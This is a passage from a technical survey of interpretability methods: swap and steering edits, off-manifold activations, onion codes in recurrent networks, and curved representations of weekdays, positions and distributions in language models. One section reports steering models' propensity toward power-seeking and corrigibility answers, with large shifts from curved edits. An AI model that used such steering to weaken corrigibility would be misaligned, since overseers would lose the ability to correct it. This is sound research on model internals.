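and h₁ equals h₂ on every input, so the two cancel and only the last two coordinates determine the sign of y. With (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, swapping the second coordinate gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to −1, which is exactly the source's output, although neither of the coordinates that normally decide it has changed. Every value in the edited state occurs on some input, and only the combination is new. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks, because it requires two rows of a weight matrix to be multiples of each other. It could still arise if the inputs vary in only a few directions.

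### Harmless divergence

In the three-unit circuit, multiplying the vector (2, 0, 5, −3) by W gives zero. Adding it to any state therefore leaves all three units unchanged, even though it is seven times as long as the shift that activated unit 3. The vector lies in the behavioural null-space, so Grant and colleagues would call it harmless for many claims. However, a researcher may edit the null-space to test whether changes there affect the network.

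The null-space of a single matrix is a subspace, but with a ReLU it need not be. For example, adding 1 to the third coordinate leaves the scores of all four natural states unchanged, because it only pushes unit 3 further below its threshold, but subtracting 1 raises the score of the first A state from 0.25 to 1.25.

The choice of activations that define the null-space also matters. Adding 1 to the third coordinate of the shifted case-1 state makes unit 3 inactive and changes the answer back to B. A displacement that is harmless on every natural state can therefore change the result of a patching experiment.

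Grant and colleagues turn the definition into a practical test. They project the edited activation onto a flat approximation of the nearby natural states, add the leftover displacement to a range of natural activations, and call it harmful if the output changes by more than a set tolerance. They warn that the test is only approximate, and its result on their own circuit depends on what counts as the output. The leftover displacement in the fourth coordinate is −0.5 for case 1, which used the hidden unit, and +0.5 for case 2, which used an ordinary one. A strict version of the test flags both cases if the output is the score s, but only case 2 if the output is the predicted class.

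Grant and colleagues' test did better in a larger synthetic setting. Liu and Chen built a two-layer network that sorts inputs into ten classes, then planted silent units and a dormant route like the one Makelov and colleagues had described. They set each detector to catch 90% of the edits that relied on a planted route and counted how many harmless null-space edits it also flagged. Grant and colleagues' test flagged 4% of the harmless edits, while three measures of distance from the natural states flagged 93% to nearly 100%, which made them almost useless for telling the two kinds of edit apart.

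Liu and Chen's own method flagged none. It reruns the edited network while holding the later units within the ranges they show on natural inputs that lead to the same output. It then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the three-unit circuit, the method would hold unit 3 at zero and so flag case 1. It would not flag case 2, because unit 1 stays within its natural range. The ten-class network was an easy test because its designers knew which units were silent. They later planted harder routes in language models.

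### Changes that appear only in some contexts

An edit may look harmless in every context a researcher tries and still change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning a displacement that is in the behavioural null-space for some contexts but not all. It differs from what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant direction, a direction that has little effect at natural values in any context.

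Their illustration extends the three-unit circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the values of the three units, the final scores are

A = z₁ + z₂ + 0.5z₃
B = 0.25
C = z₃ + c − 1

The final layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and its biases are (0, 0.25, −1). Its input is the three unit values followed by c. The network outputs the class with the highest score. If classes tie, it outputs the one listed first.

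After the shift, the case-1 state has z₃ = 0.5 and the other two units at zero. A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is larger. Whether the edit succeeds therefore depends on c, which has nothing to do with the choice between A and B.

Natural states produce C only when c exceeds 1.25. Grant and colleagues say that the context would not naturally produce C below c = 1, where C's score rises above zero, but that score must also exceed B's fixed 0.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network gives an answer that no natural state would give in the same context. The shifted case-2 state, which does not activate unit 3, has the normal threshold of 1.25.

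Below 0.75, the answer is A only because of the tie-break, and the tie between A and B comes from the particular numbers chosen. Lowering B's score to 0.2 makes A win outright, and the answer still switches to C at 0.75.

Strictly, the shift from B to A is not in the null-space in any of these contexts, because it is meant to change the answer. The definition does fit the displacement between the edited state and a natural A state, which leaves the predicted class unchanged up to 0.75 and changes it from 0.75 to 1.25.

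If all the test prompts had c below 0.75, IIA would be 100% and the hidden unit would go unnoticed. To rule out such changes, researchers would have to test every context, which Grant and colleagues regard as infeasible. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and vary the context in their tests.

### The possible outcomes

An edit that fails to set a variable cleanly can lead to three results, and IIA does not distinguish them well.

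- **No effect.** The network keeps the base's answer. The edit may lie in the behavioural null-space, the chosen axis may have the same value for both inputs, or the coordinates left unchanged may outweigh the one that was swapped. IIA counts a failure, and the variable looks absent or unused.
- **A wrong answer.** The network gives a third answer, ties or produces no clear answer. IIA counts the same failure, but the evidence is different. If the first coordinate of the weekday network were irrelevant, all 42 swaps would leave the base's day in place. Only 8 do, so the other 34 show that the edit reached something the network uses, even though 22 of them fail.
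- **The right answer by an unused route.** The network gives the predicted answer through a hidden pathway or a combination of values that no input produces. IIA counts a success, which may be the only sign the researcher sees until a change of context exposes the difference.

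## Small trained networks where linear edits miss a variable in use

Researchers do not know in advance which variables a trained network uses, so to show that a failed edit is a false negative, they need separate evidence that the network uses the variable. One way to get this evidence is to choose a task that is impossible without the variable. For example, a network that can repeat a random sequence must have stored every token in it.

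### Repeating a sequence

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, used this task in an early study of codes that linear swaps miss. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the state. At each step a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, and blends it in:

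h_new = (1 − z)·h_old + z·u

The gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and sets how much of that coordinate the candidate overwrites.

The input was a sequence of one to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, followed by a start marker. The GRU then had to output the sequence, receiving each token it produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes. Those with 48 coordinates repeated 95% of new sequences without an error, and those with 64 repeated 97%. The state at the start marker must hold the tokens and their order, because it is the only link between input and output.

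The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace. To test it, the team used a version of DAS that also learns which coordinates belong to which position.

1. Take a target sequence, such as "b d a c", and pick some positions at random, such as the first and third.
2. Make the base by putting random tokens at those positions, and the source by putting random tokens at all the others.
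3. In the rotated space, copy the coordinates assigned to the chosen positions from source to base.
4. Let the GRU produce its output from the edited state. The swap succeeds only if the whole output matches the target.

Gradient descent trains the assignment along with the rotation, and each rotated coordinate belongs to at most one position.

The team also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that stores "d is followed by a" can find its next output by looking up the token it has just produced. Changing one token requires swapping two pairs, so the source must have the same neighbouring tokens as the base.

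| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated exactly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap of single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap of token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit by magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both kinds of swap work on the largest networks and fail almost completely on the two smallest. The task requires the small networks to use every token, but a researcher who saw only the swap results might conclude that these networks do not represent individual tokens.

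### The onion code

Csordás and colleagues found a possible explanation in the gates. In the largest networks, the gates for different coordinates close sharply at different positions, so each coordinate keeps the value it held when its gate closed. In the networks of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, so successive tokens enter the state at different strengths. They call the result an onion representation, in which a token has the same direction at every position and its scale encodes the position, with the first token largest.

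The network decodes the state one token at a time. The output layer picks the token that dominates the state. The GRU receives this token as its next input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the second token dominant. In a toy version, each token's scale was set to 0.4 times that of the one before. The later tokens then add up to at most 0.67 times the current one, so they cannot outweigh it. All five toy networks learned the task perfectly.

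To edit such a code, the team replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference:

h' = h + s(j)·(E_new − E_old)
s(j) = g·γʲ + βj + b

E_new and E_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, and g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each coordinate. This edit succeeded 83% of the time at size 48 and 87% at size 64. With γ and β both fixed at 1, accuracy fell to 21%, so the edit depends on learning how scale changes with position.

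The single-token swap had a harder test than the magnitude edit because it changed about half the tokens at once, rather than one. The pair swap is a fairer comparison because it also changed one token and would have worked if each token had its own subspace. At size 64, the pair swap reached 1% and the magnitude edit 87%. Extra flexibility does not explain this gap, since the magnitude edit fits about 2,200 numbers at that size, while a rotation and an assignment have about 2,700.

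The successful edit is a shift, since it adds a fixed vector for each combination of position, old token and new token. An even simpler onion shows why a shift can work where a swap cannot. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and let the state be a single number, the first token plus 0.4 times the second. The four sequences are then

AA = 1.4, AB = 0.6, BA = −0.6, BB = −1.4

The sign gives the first token, and subtracting that token's contribution leaves the second's. Adding −2 changes the first token from A to B whatever the second is. But a swap can only copy the source's whole number or leave the base unchanged. With AB as the base and BA as the source, changing the first token should give BB, at −1.4, while the swap can produce only 0.6 or −0.6.

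Both of those states are natural, so the swap fails without leaving the natural set. The positions share a direction, so no subspace contains one without the other. Csordás and colleagues did not measure whether their swaps produced off-manifold states. Their result shows a false negative but not its mechanism, and it concerns a code layered by magnitude rather than a smooth curve.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless list the onion beside the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The onion also fails Olah's looser definition, which the circle can satisfy, because although the onion's features combine by addition, scaling up a token's vector moves the token earlier in the sequence instead of strengthening it.

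The code is as hard to read as it is to swap. At size 64, a linear probe recovered the sequence 1% of the time and a small nonlinear network 4%, while a probe that peels off one token at a time reached 97%. On the weekday circle, a linear probe would have revealed the variable that the swap missed, but here both would have missed the sequence.

### Checking the method

A control by Csordás and colleagues tested whether DAS fails simply because the states are so small. They trained GRUs that receive blank inputs while producing their output. These networks cannot peel an onion, because they never see the token they have just produced. At size 64 they still learned the task, and pair swaps succeeded 95% of the time, so DAS can find subspaces in a state of that size. At size 48 pair swaps succeeded only 18% of the time, although the paper's text describes them as successful at all sizes. The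 size-48 networks also repeated sequences less accurately, which makes their low score hard to interpret. The evidence that DAS missed a variable in use is therefore strongest at size 64.

The magnitude edit's success is weaker evidence for the onion code itself. The edit also scores 94% on the normal networks of size 1024, which have a separate subspace for each position, and 98% on the blank-input networks of that size, which cannot use an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decay rates can imitate gates that close one after another.

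*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear alignment maps scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, while the scores of linear maps followed the network's actual performance more closely. A successful edit through a flexible map can therefore be weak evidence of how a network encodes a variable. Calling the failure of linear edits in the small GRUs a false negative requires only that their states hold the tokens, which their performance on the task already establishes.

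### Later tests on words and sequences

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with English words in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They trained a 128-unit LSTM, a relative of the GRU, on 30,000 words. Each edit changed one phoneme (a speech sound), for example turning "plant" into the pseudoword "plint". The team first checked that the unedited network could repeat both versions.

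With a pseudoword as the target, single-position swaps never succeeded. Swaps of two-position subspaces succeeded 17% of the time, and the onion edit succeeded 63% of the time. An edit that also rotated the phoneme's direction with position reached 72%. If the direction rotates and the scale shrinks as position advances, a phoneme's contribution traces a spiral, which is closer to a curved representation than the original onion.

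The edits worked better when they aimed at states like those from training. The spiral edit's accuracy rose from 72% to 87% when Momeni and colleagues left out targets containing three-phoneme strings that no training word contains. Single-position swaps reached 57% when both the original word and the target were real. This fits the concern about unnatural states, but smaller errors in an edit may be enough to spoil the output for unfamiliar words. The study covers only one network, one size and one language.

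Other recurrent networks store sequences in a simpler way. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units to copy or reverse six tokens from a set of 20. They approximated each final state as a sum of vectors, one for each token in its position. When this approximation replaced the real state, the networks produced the correct output 99.97% of the time.

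The ratio of the state's size to the number of combinations may explain the difference. Six positions and 20 symbols make 120 combinations, which fit into 256 dimensions. The task of Csordás and colleagues has 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can keep separate. In their networks, the success rate of single-token swaps rose from 18% at size 256 to 91% at size 512, where there are more dimensions than combinations. However, a good approximation by a sum does not prove that each position has its own subspace, because the onion code is also a sum.

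### A car that blurs and jumps

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will look like next, so researchers can check an edit to it by looking at the picture it produces. Wurgaft and colleagues trained one on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. A convolutional encoder compresses each colour frame of 128 × 128 pixels into 64 numbers. A GRU with a 64-dimensional state combines these with the car's action (push left, push right or do nothing), and a convolutional decoder draws the change from the current frame to the next.

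The team collected encoder activations from 100 runs, averaged them by car position and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve bends back on itself, so the wall at position −1.2 and the goal near 0.4 have neighbouring activations. As a result, the straight-line distance between two activations barely predicts how far apart the positions are along the route. Its correlation with distance along the corresponding curve of outputs was 0.06, compared with 0.99 for distance along the activation curve.

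Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the encoder activation from position −0.4 to position 0.4 through 20 waypoints. Along the chord, the decoded car was blurred or ambiguously placed at intermediate points, then jumped to the end. Along the fitted curve, it moved smoothly up the hill. They found the same contrast between jumps and ordered transitions in language models.

A linear probe could still predict the car's position from the encoder activations with an R² of about 0.95, meaning that it accounted for about 95% of the variation in position. The position was therefore almost linearly decodable, even though a straight edit could not move the car through the positions in between. Both ends of the chord were close to natural activations, so the edit would have passed a test at its endpoint alone. A test halfway along would have suggested that the network has no clear representation of the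 intermediate positions, but the smooth movement along the curve contradicts this.

The decoded frames are better evidence than the probabilities reported with them. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the distribution over positions spreads out along the chord, but they calculate it from the distances between the edited activation and the average activation for each position. A point far from the curve therefore gets a broad distribution whatever the later layers do with it. The decoded frames depend on those layers, although the published example follows only one pair of positions.

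### Training swaps to stay near natural states

If leaving the natural set of activations causes problems, researchers can try to train the swap to stay close to it. Grant and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with a known structure. Two features determine the class, one near −1 or 1 and the other near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives ten classes on a grid. They added correlated noise to the features, appended 16 coordinates of pure noise and trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the class.

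The ten class centres form a rectangular grid, not a curve, so replacing one feature's value at a centre with its value from another centre always gives one of the ten centres. Edited activations can still diverge from natural ones because the noise in the two features is correlated within each class, or because the learned axes mix the features with each other or with the extra noise.

The training method, called the counterfactual latent loss, gives each swap a natural activation to aim for. Suppose the base has features (−1, 3), the source has (1, 0), and the swap copies the second feature. The target vector c is then the average of natural activations with features (−1, 0). The loss is

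L = ½|h' − c|² − ½cos(h', c)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards matching its direction. For the synthetic task, Grant and colleagues calculated the loss only within the subspaces that carry the two features, so irrelevant noise did not count as divergence.

They compared alignments trained only on the network's output with ones trained only on this loss. They measured divergence by earth mover's distance, the average distance the edited points would have to move to match the natural distribution. The new loss cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and its IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 for the output-trained alignments. It therefore found an equally accurate swap without training on the output. But both scores were near the maximum, so this test could hardly have shown an advantage in accuracy.

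For a harder test, the team split eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained an alignment on each group and tested it on the other, and alignments trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of divergence. Divergence may not have caused the errors, because the runs used three training objectives, and an objective that finds better axes could both reduce divergence and raise accuracy.

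The loss cannot remove the geometric limits on swaps. If no input produces the required combination of values, there are no natural activations to match. If the subspace is too small for a curve, the researcher might notice that the loss stays high, but training cannot enlarge the subspace. Grant and colleagues add that lower divergence reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

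### From small networks to large ones

Strong controls are more practical in small networks because they are easier to retrain. Csordás and colleagues retrained their GRUs at six sizes, with and without feedback, to find out whether the code or the search method was at fault. Doing the same with a large language model would mean retraining it from scratch. An example from one small network is enough to prove that linear swaps can miss a variable in use, but studying more small networks would not show how often this happens in language models.

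The problem may shrink as networks grow, since the largest networks in the repeat task had a separate subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues argue that it could return in language models, which must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. An onion representation also has to be decoded in order, which suits repetition but not tasks that need arbitrary access to earlier tokens. Transformers have less need for one because their attention layers can retrieve information from earlier positions directly.

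Zhang and McCoy's sums accounted for 94% of the variation in the states of their small networks. In three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the same kind of sum accounted for more than 60% of the variation in states at the full stop of simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The remaining variation could come from a curved or layered code, or from information other than the three content words in the sum.

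## Steering experiments in language models

Language models can answer simple arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. These all have a fixed order, so a researcher can move an activation from one answer towards another and check whether the output passes through the answers in between. Wurgaft and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the straight path between two answers with a path that follows a fitted curve.

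### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

A typical question was "What day is four days after Monday?" The experiment went as follows.

1. The team recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, after layer 28 of 32, and averaged the activations that shared a correct answer. This gave one average for each weekday, month, letter or age.
2. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
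3. For a pair of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, they marked 50 points along the chord between the two averages and 50 along the curve.
4. They took 16 questions from the same task, replaced the last-token activation with each point in turn, and recorded the probability of every possible answer. All other tokens went into a single "other" category.

They tested all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 random pairs in each of the other tasks.

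Along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, whereas along the chord it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, much as the car jumped to its destination in the mountain-car model. Near the middle of some chords, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the example of a path from Monday to Friday, where the model predicts tokens that are not days partway along the chord.

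The jumps do not depend on an order that the model learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, gave the model a random walk of 2,048 nouns over it, and fitted a surface to the activations. Steering across the surface moved the output along one row or column at a time, while steering along the straight path again made it jump.

As in the car example, the problem arises only with partial moves. The chord and the curve meet at both ends, so replacing the Monday average with the Friday average reveals no problem. But a researcher who moves halfway along the chord, expecting Wednesday, gets an activation that is off the curve.

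The experiment also did not test the most common kind of steering, in which researchers add a vector to whatever activation the input produces. It replaced the question's activation with each point on the chord. The results therefore do not show what happens when a researcher adds the difference between the Monday and Tuesday activations to an activation for Thursday.

### Scoring the outputs

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the team fitted a second curve, this time to the model's unedited answers. They averaged the output probabilities for each correct answer, took square roots, and fitted a smooth curve through the results. The distance between an edited output p and a natural output q is

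D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible answers plus "other". D is 0 when the two outputs are identical and grows as their probability falls on different answers. A path's score is the sum of the distances from each of its 50 outputs to the nearest point on the output curve, so a lower score means a more natural path.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the chord | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
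| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The chord scores worse on every task, but its weekday total, 0.93 over 50 outputs, is small. If an edited output is split evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output puts all its probability on Monday, the distance between them is −log √0.5, or 0.35. Fewer than three such outputs would account for the entire total, so most of the outputs along a typical weekday chord must be close to natural ones.

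This is compatible with the jumps because the score does not measure order. A path that switched cleanly from Monday to Thursday, with no mixed outputs in between, would score almost zero despite skipping two days. The score therefore misses part of what is wrong with the chord, and the sequence of answers is better evidence. The score also does not provide a general threshold for unnatural output, since the curve scores 5.21 on ages, more than five times the chord's score on weekdays.

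The edits for the two paths differed in a way that could favour the curve. Points on the chord replaced the whole activation, while points on the curve replaced only its 64 principal components and left the rest of the question's activation unchanged. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because both edits overwrite the same variation in the weekday and letter tasks, and the gap between the scores there is about as large as for months and ages. The weekday task has only 49 questions and the letter task only 48, so their activations vary in fewer than 49 directions, and the principal components can capture all of them.

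### Is the fitted curve natural?

An output scores as natural if it is near a curve that the researchers constructed. The curve passes through the average of the real outputs for each answer, but is interpolated between those averages. The curve through the activations is constructed the same way.

Gupta and colleagues found evidence that weekdays form separate clusters, which makes this concern serious. They also measured how strongly small changes to the activation at layer 2 affect the activation at layer 28. Earlier research had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues found seven such regions around the weekday ring, one at each day, with much greater sensitivity in the arcs between them. The low-sensitivity regions extend beyond the ring like spokes. By this measure, a point on the curve midway between two days is not typical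 of natural activations either.

The choice of layer may explain why the path along the curve looked smooth. The output changed more gradually when Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 28 than at layer 2. Only four layers remain after layer 28, so the activation there may already represent the coming answer more than the day mentioned in the question. The questions also matter. At the end of Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, weekday names receive 74% of the next-token probability, compared with 2% at the end of ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

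Steering along the curve can also fail. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation along the ring towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour barely changed, although it should have if the arc encoded the time of day. A straight shift of the same length, along the part of the "late" minus "early" difference that lies off the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore uses the time of day here but stores it mostly outside the ring.

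Conversely, a point off the curve may be natural. Wurgaft and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days and averaged the activations separately for small and large additions. The averages formed circles arranged roughly as a cylinder, and the model's answers were less certain for larger additions. An activation off the circle for small additions could therefore lie on the circle for large ones.

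The fitted curve does not always score best on its own measure. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative using the same model, layer, tasks and measure. They note that the fitted curve requires labelled class averages and an advance decision about whether the curve should close. Their method needs neither, because it learns a path from the distances between outputs. It scored 12 times better than the baselines on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse on letters and ages. These results show that a path away from the fitted curve can achieve a low score, but not that it passes through more natural activations, because the training objective resembles the score. Oozeer and colleagues do not claim that a smooth manifold exists, and they describe their data as finite and clustered.

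This means that "natural" in this experiment refers to a useful reference curve, but the chord is still flawed because it skips answers that the model can produce.

### The reverse experiment

Wurgaft and colleagues partly address this concern by running the experiment in reverse. They chose natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them, rather than following the activation curve and checking the outputs. They call the resulting path a pullback.

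1. They took 20 evenly spaced points on the output curve between two answers. Each point is a target set of probabilities.
2. They started with a straight path between the two average activations and adjusted it until inserting its points into the model produced outputs close to the targets. The search could change only the first 32 principal components.
3. They measured how closely the adjusted path followed the activation curve.

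The measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the path to the curve) / (sum of squared distances from the path to its own mean)

A path that lies exactly on the curve has an R² of 1. The table compares the adjusted path with the chord.

| Task | Pullback | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In all four tasks, the search moved off the chord towards the activation curve, although the target outputs were chosen without using that curve. This is evidence that the curve is more than a convenient way to plot the activations. If the intermediate outputs had been equally easy to produce from anywhere, the search could have stayed much closer to where it started.

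Some of the agreement is unsurprising, however, because a path from Monday to Thursday has to produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way, and the average activations for those days already do that. The experiment also takes its targets and its score from the same output curve, so it cannot show that the model naturally produces the outputs between one day and the next. On ages, where R² is 0.47, the path found by the search differs substantially from the fitted curve.

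Three of the four results, those for months, letters and ages, are weaker because Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty that kept the activation's length close to a value interpolated between the lengths at the two ends. Without it, the search could drift into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin", meaning unusually long activations that still produce the target outputs, so natural outputs do not guarantee natural activations. The penalty may also have pushed the path towards the curve. If a ring is centred on the origin, all activations on it have the same length and those along a chord are shorter, so keeping the length constant moves a path from the chord towards the ring. The weekday result is the cleanest of the four because its search reached 0.77 without the penalty.

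The reverse experiment therefore supports the claim that the straight path misses activations needed for the model to give an ordered sequence of answers. It is not evidence that every activation that gives a natural answer is natural.

### Steering a mean and changing the variance

Steering weekday activations along a chord, the straight line between two points on the curve, makes the model give the wrong answer or no answer. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports that a straight shift moved the intended variable correctly but also changed another variable.

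In the study, researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be read as a predicted distribution over these numbers. After about 100 numbers, the predicted distribution closely matched the one the list was drawn from. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the model's activations traced a curved path.

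They then subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700. Adding half of this difference to an activation for 300 should give a prediction centred on 500 with the same spread. The steered predictions reached 500, but their variance was far too large. Moving along a curve fitted through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

Linear probes on the last layer identified the mean with 99% accuracy, but shifting an activation along the difference between the probe directions for means of 700 and 300 also distorted the spread. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for means close to those two, as would be expected if the relevant direction changes along the curve.

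Nothing in the task itself forces the path to be curved. Before a language model converts its scores (logits) into probabilities, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ corresponds to the score

−(x − μ)²/2σ² = −x²/2σ² + μx/σ² − μ²/2σ²

for each number x. The last term is the same for every x, so it has no effect on the probabilities. With σ fixed, the rest changes in a straight line as μ changes. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the bell curve for 500, with the correct spread. A network that stored the mean along the corresponding straight line could be steered linearly without error.

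Llama's scores must depart from this ideal somewhere, plausibly in the tails. The number 300 is four standard deviations from a mean of 700, so a true bell curve gives it almost no probability. If the model's score for 300 does not fall as low as it should, 300 remains too likely after averaging, and the steered prediction is too wide. Training does little to correct errors in such rare cases. This explanation follows from the formula, but the study did not test it.

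Real inputs can also lead the model to make wide predictions. The study included lists with standard deviations of up to 200. In another test, the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through the list. The mean of the prediction adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to recover. The steered activation has left the set of activations for a standard deviation of 100, but the width of its prediction alone does not show that no input could produce that activation.

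The edit would count as a success if the test checked only the mean, but as a failure if it required a bell curve with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. In both cases the model represents the mean, and the shift changes it.

### Curvature and strength

If curvature causes these problems, they should get worse as curvature increases. Researchers cannot adjust the curvature of a variable in a language model while holding everything else fixed, so *Curveball Steering* used artificial activations.

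The researchers placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere, mapped the sphere into 512 dimensions and added a little noise. They then shifted points from one class towards the other along the difference between the class averages. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 20 and the curvature setting, κ, from 0.1 to 20, with the sphere's radius set to 10/κ. For comparison, they also moved points along a curved path.

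Below a curvature of 2, the two methods performed about equally well. Above about 8, the linear method did much worse because it pushed points off the surface. At any given curvature, the gap between the methods widened as the steering strength increased. The curved method ended about as close to the target class average as the linear method, or closer, in 73% of the conditions, and had no advantage in the rest.

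The value of 8 is not a general limit, because the distance from the original sphere rises smoothly with curvature and has no threshold. By the formula for a step along a tangent, a step of length 1 ends 0.10 outside the sphere at a curvature of 2, 0.35 at 8 and 0.62 at 20. The value also depends on the units, because doubling the size of every activation would halve the curvature without changing the shape. The important quantity is the length of the step relative to the radius, so a strength that is harmless for one variable can be far too large for another.

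The simulation has no network to process the shifted points, so it shows only that they leave the surface. The study's experiments on language models measure behaviour, but the shape of the variable is less certain there. In Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering changed the probability of choosing answers that expressed four traits, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, while the curved method changed it by 6.7 to 93.4 points. The curved edits show that the edited layer has more influence on these choices than the linear results alone might suggest.

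The curved method also adapts the size and direction of the edit to each activation, which could also explain that difference. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were mixed too. The curved method had a stronger effect than linear steering on power-seeking (47 points against 16) but a slightly weaker one on corrigibility (17 against 21). Another language model rated rudeness on a scale of 100, and linear steering raised that rating by 86 points, while the curved method raised it by 26. Unlike weekdays, these traits have no known order that could be used to check whether an edit passed through the right intermediate values.

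### One vector with four effects

Increasing the strength of a shift can also change its effect. In the note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. Each strength produces only one of these behaviours, such as writing responses with negative sentiment.

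In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that produce different behaviours on their own, but whose sum produces a third, unrelated behaviour. The two results contradict both parts of Olah's account of linear representation, in which scaling a feature makes it stronger and features combine by addition.

In experiments that shift an activation by a·v, researchers normally read v as the kind of change and a as the amount. If the kind of change can also depend on a, then a failure at one strength is weak evidence about the direction at other strengths. Two researchers who each tested Hewitt's vector at a different one of its four strengths would reach different conclusions about which behaviour the direction stands for.

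The result does not demonstrate a curved variable, because Hewitt trained the vector to have these effects and did not trace how activations change as a property of the input varies. The pattern also does not require curvature. Suppose adding a·v gives three possible responses the scores 0, a − 1 and 2a − 4, which are all linear in a. The first response scores highest when a is below 1, the second when a is between 1 and 3, and the third when a is above 3.

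One possible objection is that a vector found by optimisation is artificial and is weak evidence about the features the model uses. Hewitt replies that differences between class averages are no more natural, because averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and that optimised vectors steer better. The average of several points on a ring is not on the ring, which gives the first argument some support. But better steering is not evidence that a vector keeps activations within the natural set. The experiments show that a direction with several unrelated effects exists, but not how often a vector computed from class averages behaves the same way.

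## Swapping experiments on curved variables in language models

Steering along a chord fails in the middle, where no natural activation lies. A swap can avoid the middle because it replaces one complete value with another. Its success depends on which part of the activation the researcher replaces, what replaces it, and whether the network could reach the resulting state without intervention. Flat edits of curved variables work well in several experiments on language models.

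Engels and colleagues developed a method that later work adapted. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they took the activations at the weekday's token, kept the top five principal components and fitted a linear map from those components to a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they inserted the ideal point for Thursday, calculated from the label alone. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, in case it also encoded the weekday.

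In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this edit moved the answer almost as far as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than copying the five principal components from a real run, but that comparison favours the circle edit, because the principal-component swap left the rest of the base activation in place, including any other trace of Monday. When the team inserted points off the circle, Mistral's answer followed the angle of those points, so an edit at the wrong radius can still succeed if its angle is right.

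### Numbers on a helix

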